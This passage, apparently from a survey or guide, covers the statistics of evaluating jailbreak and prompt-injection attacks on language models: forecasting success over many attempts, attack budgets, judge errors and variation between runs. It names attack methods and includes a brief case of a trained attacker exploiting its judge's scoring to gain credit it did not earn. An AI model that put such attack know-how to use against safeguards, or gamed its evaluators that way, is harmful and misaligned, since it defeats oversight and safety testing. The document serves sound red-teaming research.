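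Feng and colleagues deal with this by modelling the goals together. They assume that each goal has its own fixed success chance per attempt, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, with two shape parameters, here called $a$ and $b$. Given a goal's success chance, its number of successes in $M$ independent attempts follows the ordinary binomial distribution, so the combination is called Beta-Binomial. A computer finds the values of $a$ and $b$ that make the observed success counts most likely. The expected share of goals that survive $N$ attempts is then

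$$\frac{\Gamma(a+b)\,\Gamma(b+N)}{\Gamma(b)\,\Gamma(a+b+N)}\;\approx\;\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The approximation on the right is a power law: every tenfold increase in attempts divides the surviving share by the same factor, $10^a$. A small $a$ means that many goals have success chances close to zero, so the surviving share falls slowly.

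Their preferred version starts from the success rate already measured at $M$ attempts, $r_M$, and uses only the fitted value of $a$:

$$\hat r_N = 1-(1-r_M)\left(\frac{M}{N}\right)^{a}$$

If an attacker achieves 60% of its goals within 100 attempts and $a$ is 0.4, for instance, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested this with three attackers, two targets and two judges on 159 harmful requests. They used results from 100 attempts to forecast the rate at 1,000. The average error over the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the shortcut. For random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate was 92.6%, the forecast was 89.4% and the shortcut gave 77.2%. The largest error was about six points, so a forecast lead of three or four points between two attackers means little. Half of the true rates were above 97%, which left those forecasts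 almost no room to be too high.

The method can also forecast how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a 95% success rate. In three examples, the forecasts were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These errors are larger in relative terms because the curve is nearly flat near 95%, so a small error in the success rate produces a large error in the number of attempts.

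Biroli argues that the success rate doesn't follow a clean power law. In experiments on two Qwen2.5 models with 400 harmful requests, the exponent ($a$ in the formula above) rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. With an exponent of 0.1, making ten times as many attempts removes only a fifth of the surviving goals, whereas with an exponent of 2 it removes 99%. Biroli's own model assumes fewer nearly impossible goals than a Beta distribution does, and its exponent keeps rising with more attempts.

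Biroli fitted both models to results from 100 altered prompts per request, with up to 300 responses to each prompt, and forecast the outcome of up to 10,000 altered prompts with one response each. The fits could therefore use up to 30,000 responses per request, compared with the 100 attempts that Feng and colleagues used. Biroli's forecasts of the surviving share were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 1.7 on the smaller target model and 1.9 on the larger. Biroli's model also did better when a stricter judge labelled the responses, which is important because a human check had found that only 14% of the successes flagged by the main judge on the smaller target model were really harmful. Most of the attacks added random noise to the target's internal representation of the prompt, which an outsider who can only send text can't do,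 but a smaller test with altered letters supported the same structure.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure error differently and over different ranges. Feng and colleagues measured errors in percentage points up to 1,000 attempts, while Biroli measured the ratio of forecast to actual surviving goals up to 10,000. On the smaller Qwen model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Their accuracy differed only after fewer than one goal in a thousand had survived, when an error in forecasting survivors hardly changes the success rate. The Beta method therefore seems accurate enough to rank two attackers at several times the tested budget if the forecast gap between them is wide, but it is much less reliable for estimating how many goals would survive a very long attack.

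Both methods work poorly at the extremes. In a finite set of goals, only the hardest goal eventually remains unmet, and from then on the curve reflects that goal more than the attacker. Biroli thinks this explains earlier reports that success suddenly speeds up at large budgets. A Beta distribution can't give 70 goals a success chance of exactly zero, so its forecast for the invented attacker B would keep climbing towards 100%, although B never passes 30%. Neither method covers attackers that learn from earlier attempts, because both assume that a goal's success chance stays the same.

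### What to count as the budget

So far the budget has mostly meant the number of attempts, but one attempt can cost far more than another. Each way of measuring the budget favours some attackers over others.

| Unit | Useful for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts or target calls | Rate limits and the risk of detection | Prompt length, the attacker's own models, preparation |
| Tokens | The amount of text processed | Large models cost more per token than small ones |
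| Computation | Putting different kinds of attacker on one scale | Closed models, whose size is secret |
| Money | A tester's actual spending | Prices change and differ between buyers |
| Time | Deadlines | Faster hardware and parallel work |

He and colleagues count calls to the target, because every attacker without access to the target's internals has to make them and testers can observe them directly. Providers also limit calls and may suspend accounts that send suspicious requests. The count includes refusals, blocked responses and responses used for warming up, and ten responses returned in one batch count as ten calls. The researchers record calls to the attacker's own model separately.

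Those separate records can change which agent ranks higher. He and colleagues built an attacker and tested it with and without an extra step that checks each rewritten prompt and has it rewritten again if it fails. With at most 20 target calls per goal, the success rates were similar, at 77.6% with the step and 81.0% without it. But the version with the step called the attacker model an average of 19 times per goal, compared with seven for the other version, and counting only target calls would have hidden most of that difference.

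Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, instead add everything up as computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token. They apply this to the target, the judge and any attacker model, and charge extra for attacks that use the target's internal gradients. They compared three attackers on a version of the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3:

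| Attacker | Success within ten steps | Computation per goal to reach 50% success, in trillions of operations |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR, which revises its prompts with an attacker model | 75% | 79.9 |
| JailBroken, which picks from ready-made templates | 67% | 40.9 |
| GCG, which optimises a suffix using gradients | 52% | 521.2 |

PAIR ranks first when the limit is ten steps. The templates need the least computation to reach 50%, about half as much as PAIR. GCG ranks last on both measures, and needs more than twelve times as much computation as the templates to reach 50%.

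Unlike time, the amount of computation does not depend on the hardware or on how many jobs run at once. An attacker whose attempts are independent can make them all simultaneously, but one that learns from each response has to wait for it. He and colleagues object that nobody outside the companies that run closed models can calculate how much computation those models use. They add that two attacks with equal computation may expose the attacker to the target very different numbers of times.

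Tokens are easier to count. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) plots success rates against the average number of tokens per query. The attackers PAIR and GTA score well but use far more tokens than some rivals with competitive rates. Testers still have to decide which model's tokens to count. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) describes an attack that surrounds a request with long stretches of harmless text. Its token budget includes only the tokens the target processes and excludes those used to generate the harmless text, on the grounds that an attacker generates it once, in advance, with a smaller model.

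That is reasonable for someone who will reuse the text on thousands of goals, but less so for someone with a single goal. The same question arises for attackers that developers train before the test, such as ADV-LLM and OpenAI's GPT-Red. If preparation costs $F$ and each goal then costs $v$ to attack, the cost per goal over $G$ goals is $F/G+v$. A trained attacker's cost per goal can therefore be much higher in a test of 100 goals than over a year of daily use, so a comparison should give $F$ and $v$ separately.

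A judge is part of the attack and belongs in its budget if the judge's verdicts are used to guide the attacker or decide when it stops. If the tester uses the judge only to score the results afterwards, it is the tester's expense. Ehghaghi and colleagues include the judge in the budgets of all three attackers.

Stopping at the first success also means that attackers use different numbers of attempts under the same limit. With a limit of ten attempts per goal, the invented attacker A uses 6.5 per goal on average. B uses 7.6, because it makes all ten attempts on each of the 70 goals it can't achieve. If the company instead fixed the total number of attempts and let each attacker move its unused ones to harder goals, A would have more to move.

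He and colleagues count target calls and attacker-model calls separately instead of combining them into one number. They choose a success rate, such as 60%, and record how many calls of each kind an attacker needs to reach it. One attacker clearly beats another if it needs no more of either kind and fewer of at least one. Among the attackers that use a language model, none needed the fewest calls of both kinds at every success rate they tried.

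### Time to the first success

Many testers care most about how soon an attacker succeeds. Some runs end without a success, which complicates averaging the time to first success. If a run fails for 24 hours, testers know only that success would have taken longer than 24 hours, which statisticians call a censored observation.

Leaving out failed runs can make a weaker attacker look faster. The invented attacker B takes two attempts on average when it succeeds, whereas A takes ten if nobody stops it. By that measure B is five times as fast, even though it never achieves 70 of the 100 goals. Averaging over all the goals doesn't work either, because B's time on those 70 is infinite. Measuring the cost of reaching a fixed success rate has the same problem. On another version of Tulu 3, neither PAIR nor GCG reached 50% within ten steps, so Ehghaghi and colleagues had to record an infinite cost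 for both, although PAIR had the higher success rate and used far less computation.

Restricted mean survival time solves this by capping every run at a fixed limit $\tau$. If $T$ is the time of the first success, the measure is

$$\mathrm{E}[\min(T,\tau)]=\int_0^{\tau} S(t)\,dt$$

where $S(t)$ is the share of runs that have not succeeded by time $t$. If every run continues until it succeeds or reaches the limit, the tester can simply enter $\tau$ for each failure and take the average. Runs that break off for unrelated reasons, such as a power cut, need a method that allows for the missing time, such as the Kaplan–Meier estimator. A lower result is better for the attacker, and the measure rewards early success as well as frequent success.

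The figures of 6.5 attempts for A and 7.6 for B are restricted means with a limit of ten attempts. The ranking depends on the limit. With a limit of five, B is very slightly ahead, at 4.08 attempts against 4.10, but with a limit of six, A is ahead. The success rates cross earlier, at three attempts. The restricted means take longer to reverse because B's early successes still lower its mean.

Restricted means and final success rates can also disagree in real tests. He et al. report the average number of target calls, counting each failure as the full 100 calls, which makes the average a restricted mean. Against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP averaged 16.2 calls and Best-of-N averaged 27.4, although Best-of-N had the higher success rate after 100 calls. Klees et al. discuss a related measure for fuzzers, the area under the curve of crashes over time. They warn that it can favour a fuzzer that finds five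 crashes steadily over one that finds ten at the last moment, so they don't consider it a replacement for the plot of that curve.

The details of such a measure can matter a lot. In *SEEDSMITH*, a fuzzing paper, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models write starting inputs aimed at particular bugs. They ran each fuzzer ten times for 24 hours on each of 23 known bugs, and calculated the restricted mean with and without the new inputs. They divided one by the other and combined the ratios with a geometric mean, which averages multiples instead of differences. If only one set-up failed in all ten runs, they counted its time as 24 hours, which understates the gain if the bug would have taken a week to find.

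Zhu and colleagues report that AFL++, a successor to AFL, triggered crashes 11.5 times faster with the new inputs. Most of this speed-up comes from five bugs that the inputs triggered immediately, before the fuzzer had changed anything. They recorded a time of one second for each of these bugs, so the ratio is 86,400 when the other set-up took the full 24 hours. On the 15 other bugs that AFL++ triggered with either set-up, their results give a speed-up of only about 1.2.

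The one second also leaves out the time the language models took to write the inputs, which averaged 678 seconds per bug, at an average cost of $5.28. Adding 678 seconds to each time reduces the overall speed-up for AFL++ from 11.5 to about 2.7. Zhu and colleagues call the preparation negligible beside a 24-hour run. That is fair if the aim is to find a bug at all, since AFL++ never triggered two of the five bugs without the new inputs. But for bugs it would have found within an hour anyway, the preparation takes up much of the time saved.

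## Errors in judging whether an attack succeeded

The success curves in the previous section assume that the judge is always right. Real judges count some refusals and useless answers as successes, and they miss some real successes. These errors can bias a comparison because they don't affect every attacker equally. Some attackers elicit responses that are harder to judge, and an attacker that makes more attempts gives the judge more chances to be wrong.

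### How errors change a measured rate

Two rates describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. Measuring either rate requires correct verdicts to compare against, which usually means careful human labels and a written definition of success.

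Suppose an attacker makes one attempt per goal and truly succeeds on a share $\alpha$ of the goals. The judge passes a share TPR of those successes, and a share FPR of the remaining failures. The expected measured rate is therefore

$$r=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

A good judge might have a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.02. If 10% of attacks truly succeed, the measured rate is 10.8%, which is close. If only 1% succeed, the measured rate is 2.9%, and about two-thirds of the successes the judge counts are false. Failed attacks then outnumber successful ones 99 to 1, so even a small false positive rate produces more false successes than there are real ones.

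Cruder judges do much worse. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming tool that reported many jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that typical pattern-matching judges have a true positive rate of about 0.9 and a false positive rate of about 0.3 against modern models. If 5% of attempts really succeed, 86% of the successes such a judge counts are false.

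A tester who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{r-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models used as judges.

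The correction becomes unstable when the TPR and FPR are close together, because it divides by the difference between them. With rates of 0.9 and 0.3, an error of three percentage points in the measured rate $r$ becomes an error of five points in the corrected rate. With rates of 0.55 and 0.45, it becomes an error of 30 points. If the two rates are equal, the judge is as likely to count a failed attack as a success as it is to count a successful one, and no formula can recover the true rate. The corrected rate can also be negative, as when the FPR is 5% and the measured rate is 3%. The tester can then conclude only that the true rate is probably low.

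### Why one judge can favour one attacker

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets that have the same true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected measured rates are 60% for one and 46% for the other. Those figures imply a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first target, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. A tester who checked only accuracy would not notice that the judge overestimates the first target's rate and underestimates the second's.

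Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which two judges often mistook a distinctive kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. The judges rarely made this error with other models.

The same arithmetic applies to two attackers and one target, because an attack changes the style of the response as well as its content. Wrapping a request in a story produces fiction, translating it may produce awkward English, and adding a string of nonsense characters may produce a confused answer that sounds harmful but contains nothing useful. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that common judges count more of these confused answers as successes. The judge used for Generation Exploitation even counted responses as successes when they contained only a marker for an unknown word or for the end of the text, until the researchers filtered them out.

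Such differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose the two pairs of error rates above belong to two attackers, and the one judged more strictly has a true success rate of 60% of goals, compared with 50% for the other. Their measured success rates would be 52% and 60%, respectively.

### False positives over many attempts

When one passed response is enough for a goal to count as achieved, repeated attempts multiply false positives just as they multiply real successes. If all $K$ attempts at a goal really fail and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that the goal still counts as achieved is

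$$1-(1-\mathrm{FPR})^K$$

With an FPR of 2%, the chance of at least one false success is 18% after ten attempts, 64% after 50 and 87% after 100. Real errors are less independent than the formula assumes, because a judge that misreads one answer to a question will probably misread similar ones. That concentrates the false successes on fewer goals, so the formula tends to overstate how many goals are affected for a given average FPR.

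The hypothetical attackers from the previous section show how judging errors affect a comparison. A has a 10% chance per attempt on all 100 goals, while B has a 50% chance per attempt on 30 goals and no chance on the other 70. For both attackers, the judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.02.

| Attempts per goal (invented) | A, true | A, measured | B, true | B, measured |
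|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.8% | 15.0% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 29.0% | 26.3% | 29.4% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 68.1% | 30.0% | 42.7% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 99.7% | 30.0% | 74.5% |

With one attempt per goal, the measured rates are almost right. With ten, the measured rates are about 68% for A and 43% for B, so A's true lead of 35 points appears as 25. The errors raise B's rate more because B has 70 goals it can never achieve, and each attempt at them is another chance for a false success. A gains little because it really achieves most of its goals. With three attempts, A is truly ahead, but the errors are just enough to put B ahead in the measured rates.

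The one-attempt correction doesn't fix this. It changes B's 42.7% to 46%, which is further from the true 30%. The formula should use the error rates after ten attempts. The FPR is then 18%, the chance that an unbroken goal counts as broken, and the TPR on the 30 goals B did break is nearly 100%. With these rates, the formula gives the correct 30%. Measuring these rates takes more human work, because a labeller has to read all ten responses before concluding that the attacker failed on a goal.

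False successes also become more common as a run goes on. The attacker achieves the easy goals early, so later attempts are mostly at hard goals, where a counted success is likely to be a mistake. B's first counted success on a goal is false 11% of the time when it comes on the first attempt and 96% of the time when it comes on the tenth. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports the same pattern for generated programs that pass their tests but contain hidden bugs, and *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports it for mathematical answers that human experts rechecked. A tester who has time to check only a few successes by hand should probably start with the late ones.

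### What happens when researchers change or check the judge

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests for each, and scored the results with three judges:

- Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of stock refusal phrases.
- A trained classifier gives each response a risk score, which it learned from people's choices between pairs of answers.
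- A rubric judge, the language model Qwen3-30B, follows written instructions to rate whether the response refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is.

Four of the attacks show how far the results depend on the judge. The rates combine all three models, or 150 cases per attack.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into four less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
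| PAIR, which revises its prompts | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception, which uses a story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The translation attack ranks first of the eight under keyword matching and last under the rubric judge. It sends the request in Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, translates the responses back into English and keeps the best one. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 responses that the classifier's scoring model had picked for one target, Vicuna, and found that 31 translated the request back instead of answering it. These responses contain no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts each one as a successful attack.

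A human had to read the responses to show that keyword matching was wrong. Disagreement between judges shows only that they can't all be right under the same definition of success. For instance, DeepInception scored zero with the classifier and 37.3% with the rubric judge. The classifier may miss harmful content in stories, the rubric judge may accept fiction that gives no practical help, or the two may be measuring different things. No judge was consistently the strictest, so choosing the lowest score wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

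The earlier test that repeated unaltered requests 100 times used the same three judges. Keyword matching gave a success rate of 100%, the classifier 80% and the rubric judge 50%. Keyword matching reached 100% because every request drew at least one answer without a listed refusal phrase, though some of these answers were incoherent. The informal human reading gave 42%. With 100 responses per request, the rubric judge could reach 50% instead of 42% by wrongly passing only about one failed response in 700. It could therefore be very accurate on single responses and still overstate the success rate.

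*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much larger check against human labels. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. They first passed every response through one judge, a version of StrongREJECT, and kept those it considered harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant harmful. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of them, or 22%, were. (The percentages printed beside the counts are the other way round, but the researchers also say that the lowest ratings were the most common.)

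They then tested four other judges on a subset that was half harmful and half harmless, and found that on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. The subset consisted largely of difficult cases, because the first judge had already removed most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The result is therefore weak evidence of how accurate these judges are on all the responses in an ordinary test, but it does show how little a second automatic judge may add once a first one has passed a response.

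The researchers also corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of successes counted by the judge that people confirmed. In their main example, this correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. Best-of-N made up to 10,000 tries per request in this study, so the judge had many chances to wrongly count a harmless answer as a success.

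Multiplying by precision is only a rough correction. It assumes each goal depends on a single passed response, but an attack may have several for the same goal, and only one needs to be a real success. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several passed responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first. They didn't label any of the responses the first judge rejected, so their data can't show how many real successes that judge missed, or whether it missed more for some attacks than others. The new ranking is good evidence that Best-of-N's lead was inflated, but weaker evidence that it was the worst of the attacks.

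In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined Garak, a widely used open-source program that runs a large collection of known attacks against a model. They ran 25 categories of attack against three targets and collected about 23,000 responses. Garak's own judges, which are mostly fixed rules, and the language model Grok 4.1 each scored every response. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. They disagreed on 97% of responses in a category of misleading claims and on about 1% in one about completing a given text.

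To decide whether Garak's judges or Grok 4.1 was right, Erez and colleagues used a third judge, GPT-5.2, with more detailed instructions. In the 22 categories, it agreed with Garak's judges 72% of the time and with Grok 4.1 89% of the time. Such figures often measure similarity more than accuracy, because two language models may make the same mistakes. A human check partly supports them, since GPT-5.2 matched one researcher's labels on 186 of 200 responses. But ten of its 14 errors were false successes, the kind that adds up over repeated attempts.

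Erez and colleagues estimate that the choice of judge could move a category's success rate by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. They based this range on how often Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed, so it indicates how large the error could be but lacks the guarantees of a statistical interval. They also found that fixed rules did better than Grok 4.1 in four of the 22 categories, so replacing every rule with a language model would have made some results worse.

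### Human labels for each attacker

The most direct remedy is to have people label a sample of responses from each attacker and estimate the judge's TPR and FPR separately for each attacker. The sample needs to include responses the judge rejected as well as ones it passed, because any successes the judge missed are among the rejected ones. If real successes are rare, the tester can label more of the passed responses and then weight the results by each group's true share of the total. It also helps if the labellers don't know which attacker produced a response.

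Using one set of labels for two attackers halves the labeling needed to compare them, but it assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how this can go wrong in a comparison of two language models on biology exam questions, where the statistics are the same as for two attackers. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind that wrongly excluded any Gemma lead.

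The judge was far worse at marking Gemma's answers. The difference between its TPR and FPR was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. When Fiedler corrected each model with its own error rates, the false confidence disappeared, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, which is useless. A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

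$$\hat\alpha=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}}-\hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the success rate in the human-labelled sample, $\hat p_{\text{labelled}}$ is the judge's rate on that sample, and $\hat p_{\text{all}}$ is its rate on the full set of responses. The method chooses the weight $\lambda$ to reduce random error. When the judge is poor, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. In the biology test, the method correctly put Gemma ahead, but the gap it estimated, 14.9 points, was too large. Fiedler concludes that testers should make weaker claims when the judge is this bad, whichever method they use.

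Any interval around a success rate should include the uncertainty about the judge. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the one-attempt case, which combines three sources of error: the limited number of test responses, and the limited numbers of human-labelled successes and failures. In large samples, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n}+(1-\hat\alpha)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0}+\hat\alpha^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2}$$

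where $n$ is the number of test responses, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of human-labelled failures and successes.

For example, suppose a judge marks 60 of an attacker's 100 responses as successes. An interval that ignores judging errors runs from about 50% to 70%. Suppose also that the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 on another 100 successes and 100 failures labeled by humans. The corrected rate is then 50%, and the interval from Lee and colleagues' method runs from about 31% to 68%. With a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, a measured rate of 50% would give an interval from 0% to 100%.

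At that point the tester would do better to use the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures must be right at least 85% of the time to improve on the human labels used to check it. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, although one was good enough on an easier set of questions.

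### Why adding more judges may not help

Combining several judges is cheaper than hiring people, but it works only if the judges make different mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong, and their average scores did not clearly match the human ratings. Erez and colleagues found that a majority vote of three language models agreed with their reference judge 88.1% of the time, slightly less often than the best of the three did alone.

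Asking one judge several times has a similar limit. Repetition averages out random changes in its verdict on the same response, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that repeated verdicts on one answer are not independent. If the judge passes a wrong answer more than half the time, a majority vote is more likely to pass it than a single verdict is.

### A final judge that the attacker has not trained against

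An attacker that uses a judge's scores to improve its attacks may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* describes two ways for an attacker to earn credit without succeeding. In one task, the attacker has to get a given piece of personal data past a detector. If it leaves the data out, the detector finds nothing, and a poorly designed scoring rule would count that as a success. In another, the judge may give credit for the wrong misbehaviour, such as a leaked phone number when the goal was to break a different policy. The researchers found cases where Claude Opus 4.8, acting as the judge, had credited the attacker with breaking the intended policy when it had not. They caution that such an error doesn't prove the attacker learned to cause it.

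The final score should therefore come from a judge that was not used to train or guide the attack. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trained an attacker on the verdicts of language models and then scored it with Garak's detectors. The trained attacker still beat the untrained model, which is better evidence of improvement than a higher score from the judge used in training. In early experiments, an attacker trained directly on a single detector produced simpler attacks and exploited the scoring more often.

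Using a separate judge for evaluation prevents an attacker from learning that judge's particular weaknesses in training, but it doesn't remove the judge's ordinary errors or the ones it shares with the training judge. Garak's detectors, for example, are the same kind of judge that Erez and colleagues found unreliable in many categories.

### Checking what actually happened

When the target is an agent that can send emails or edit files, the tester can often check its actions instead of judging its words. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a program checks which tools the agent used, what inputs it gave them, and which emails it sent. A language model judges only free text, such as the body of one email, and answers a single yes-or-no question about it. This leaves much less to interpretation, but the checks can still be wrong.

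Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, found that an existing test of hijacked agents counted some failed attacks as successes. The test counted an attack as successful if the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use. But the user's own task often needed the same tool, so an agent that ignored the attack and did that task counted as hijacked. Shaw wrote new software and used it to record 258 attack runs. The success rate for these runs was 21.7% under the old rule, and 1.2% under a rule that also checked what the agent had done with the tool. The old software had also failed to deliver 39 of the 43 planted attacks, but still counted them as trials.

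Exact checks can also err in the other direction, by counting a mostly successful attack as a failure. *AgentArmor* (2025) criticizes AgentDojo, a common test environment for agents, for requiring the exact result the attacker wanted. If the goal is to forward all of a user's unread emails and the agent forwards all but one, the attack counts as a failure. That is correct if only complete theft matters, but a company would probably want to know about partial thefts too.

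The old test had saved only overall percentages, so nobody could rescore its published results. Shaw's software saves every action with its inputs, so Shaw could score the same runs under both rules. Saving complete records lets testers apply a better judge later without repeating the attacks. Rescoring works less well if the original judge decided when each run stopped. If that judge counted a useless response as a success on the third attempt, the attacker never made a fourth, and rescoring can't show whether a fourth would have succeeded.

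## Random variation between runs and how many runs are enough

Even with a perfect judge, an attacker's score would vary between runs, so a single run can be misleading. Klees and colleagues ran the fuzzers AFL and AFLFast on the program nm 30 times each, for 24 hours per run, starting from an empty file. The median number of crashing inputs found was about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast. But one AFL run found just over 1,200 and one AFLFast run found around 800, so comparing only those two runs would have made AFL look better.

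Comparing medians can also mislead. On gif2png, AFLFast's median was 51 crashes and AFL's was 39, but the runs varied so much that chance could explain the gap, even after thirty 24-hour runs of each fuzzer. In the survey by Klees and colleagues, 12 of the 15 papers that reported repeated runs did not indicate how much the runs varied.

Attackers built on language models vary as well. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four older models each try 100 times to break into the same deliberately vulnerable server. Qwen2.5-Coder fully succeeded in 25 runs, GPT-4o-mini in 56, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 85. Even with 100 runs, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Earlier studies of this kind typically used one to ten runs. An attacker with a true success rate of 56% has about a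 12% chance of succeeding no more than once in five runs.

### What each kind of repetition measures

Chance affects an attacker's score in four places, and a different kind of repetition measures each one.

| What varies | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| The attacker's choices | Start the attacker afresh on the same goals |
| The target's sampling | Send one saved attack to the target many times |
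| The judge's sampling | Have the judge score one saved response many times |
| The goals drawn | Test more goals from the same source |

Repeating a run from scratch introduces new random variation from the attacker, the target and the judge. All of it affects the score, so the combined variation is the right one to measure when comparing attackers. Running saved attacks against the target again, and judging saved responses again, then shows where the variation comes from. If most of it comes from the judge, collecting several verdicts per response is cheaper than running more attacks, though it doesn't correct the judge's systematic errors.

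Results still vary between runs when a model's temperature is set to zero, which should make it always pick the most likely word. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on 500 software tasks, ten times in each of 12 set-ups. Within a set-up, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at normal settings. Tiny rounding differences in the computation can be enough to make an agent act differently.

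Repeated runs can't show how much the score depends on which goals the tester happened to draw. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers to the same question. The same split works for attack goals. If $p_g$ is the attacker's chance of achieving goal $g$, and $p$ is the average of these chances over all goals, the variance of a single outcome is

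$$p(1-p)=\mathrm{Var}(p_g)+\mathrm{E}\big[p_g(1-p_g)\big]$$

The between-goal part, $\mathrm{Var}(p_g)$, is large when some goals are easy and others are nearly impossible. The within-goal part, $\mathrm{E}[p_g(1-p_g)]$, is large when many goals have success probabilities near 0.5. Repeating runs on the same goals averages out the within-goal part but does not reduce the between-goal part.

*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) gives an example of variation within goals. An AI agent tried to reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. It succeeded on 56, and on 52 when the researchers repeated the test with identical settings. The totals were close, but the outcome changed for 18 flaws. The agent reproduced 11 only the first time and seven only the second. In the invented test, attackers A and B had different outcomes on 26 goals, which is not many more. A's success on the 17 goals that B missed is therefore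 weak evidence that A is especially good at them.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the intraclass correlation, which medical researchers use to check whether repeated tests agree. For red-teaming agents, it measures the share of the total variance that comes from differences between goals. It equals 1 if an agent always succeeds on some goals and always fails on the others, and 0 if every goal has the same chance of success. The two kernel tests give a value of about 0.64, so roughly a third of the variance came from chance differences between runs of the same case.

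### Attackers that learn from one goal to the next

The invented attackers start afresh on each goal, so a test of 100 goals is 100 separate runs. Other attackers, such as AutoDAN-Turbo and LLM-Fuzzer, can carry what they learn from one goal to the next. One run of such an attacker covers all 100 goals, and a lucky discovery on the third goal may help with the next 97.

Suppose an attacker attempts 100 goals in each run. In half of its runs, it happens to find a powerful strategy and achieves 80 goals, but otherwise it achieves only 40. Its average success rate is 60%, so the result of any single run is about 20 points too high or too low. A tester who treats the 100 goals in a run as independent would calculate a standard error, the typical size of the random error, of only about five points. Testing 1,000 goals in the same run wouldn't reduce the error, because the results would all depend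 on whether that run found the strategy.

The unit of analysis is therefore the run. Five runs over 100 goals give five independent scores, not 500 independent outcomes. Using only the run scores makes the estimate of variation between runs much less precise, so a tester shouldn't do it without reason. Wang simulated five runs over 100 independent questions and estimated this variation in two ways. The estimate based only on the five totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate that also used the individual questions. But the more precise estimate is valid only if chance variation on one question is independent of chance variation on another, which isn't true of an attacker that learns across goals.

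Wang points out that training a model also introduces random variation, since the random choices made in training affect every answer the model later gives. Developers who train one attacker and test it can make claims only about that attacker. To claim that their training method is better than another, they need to train several attackers with each method and compare them.

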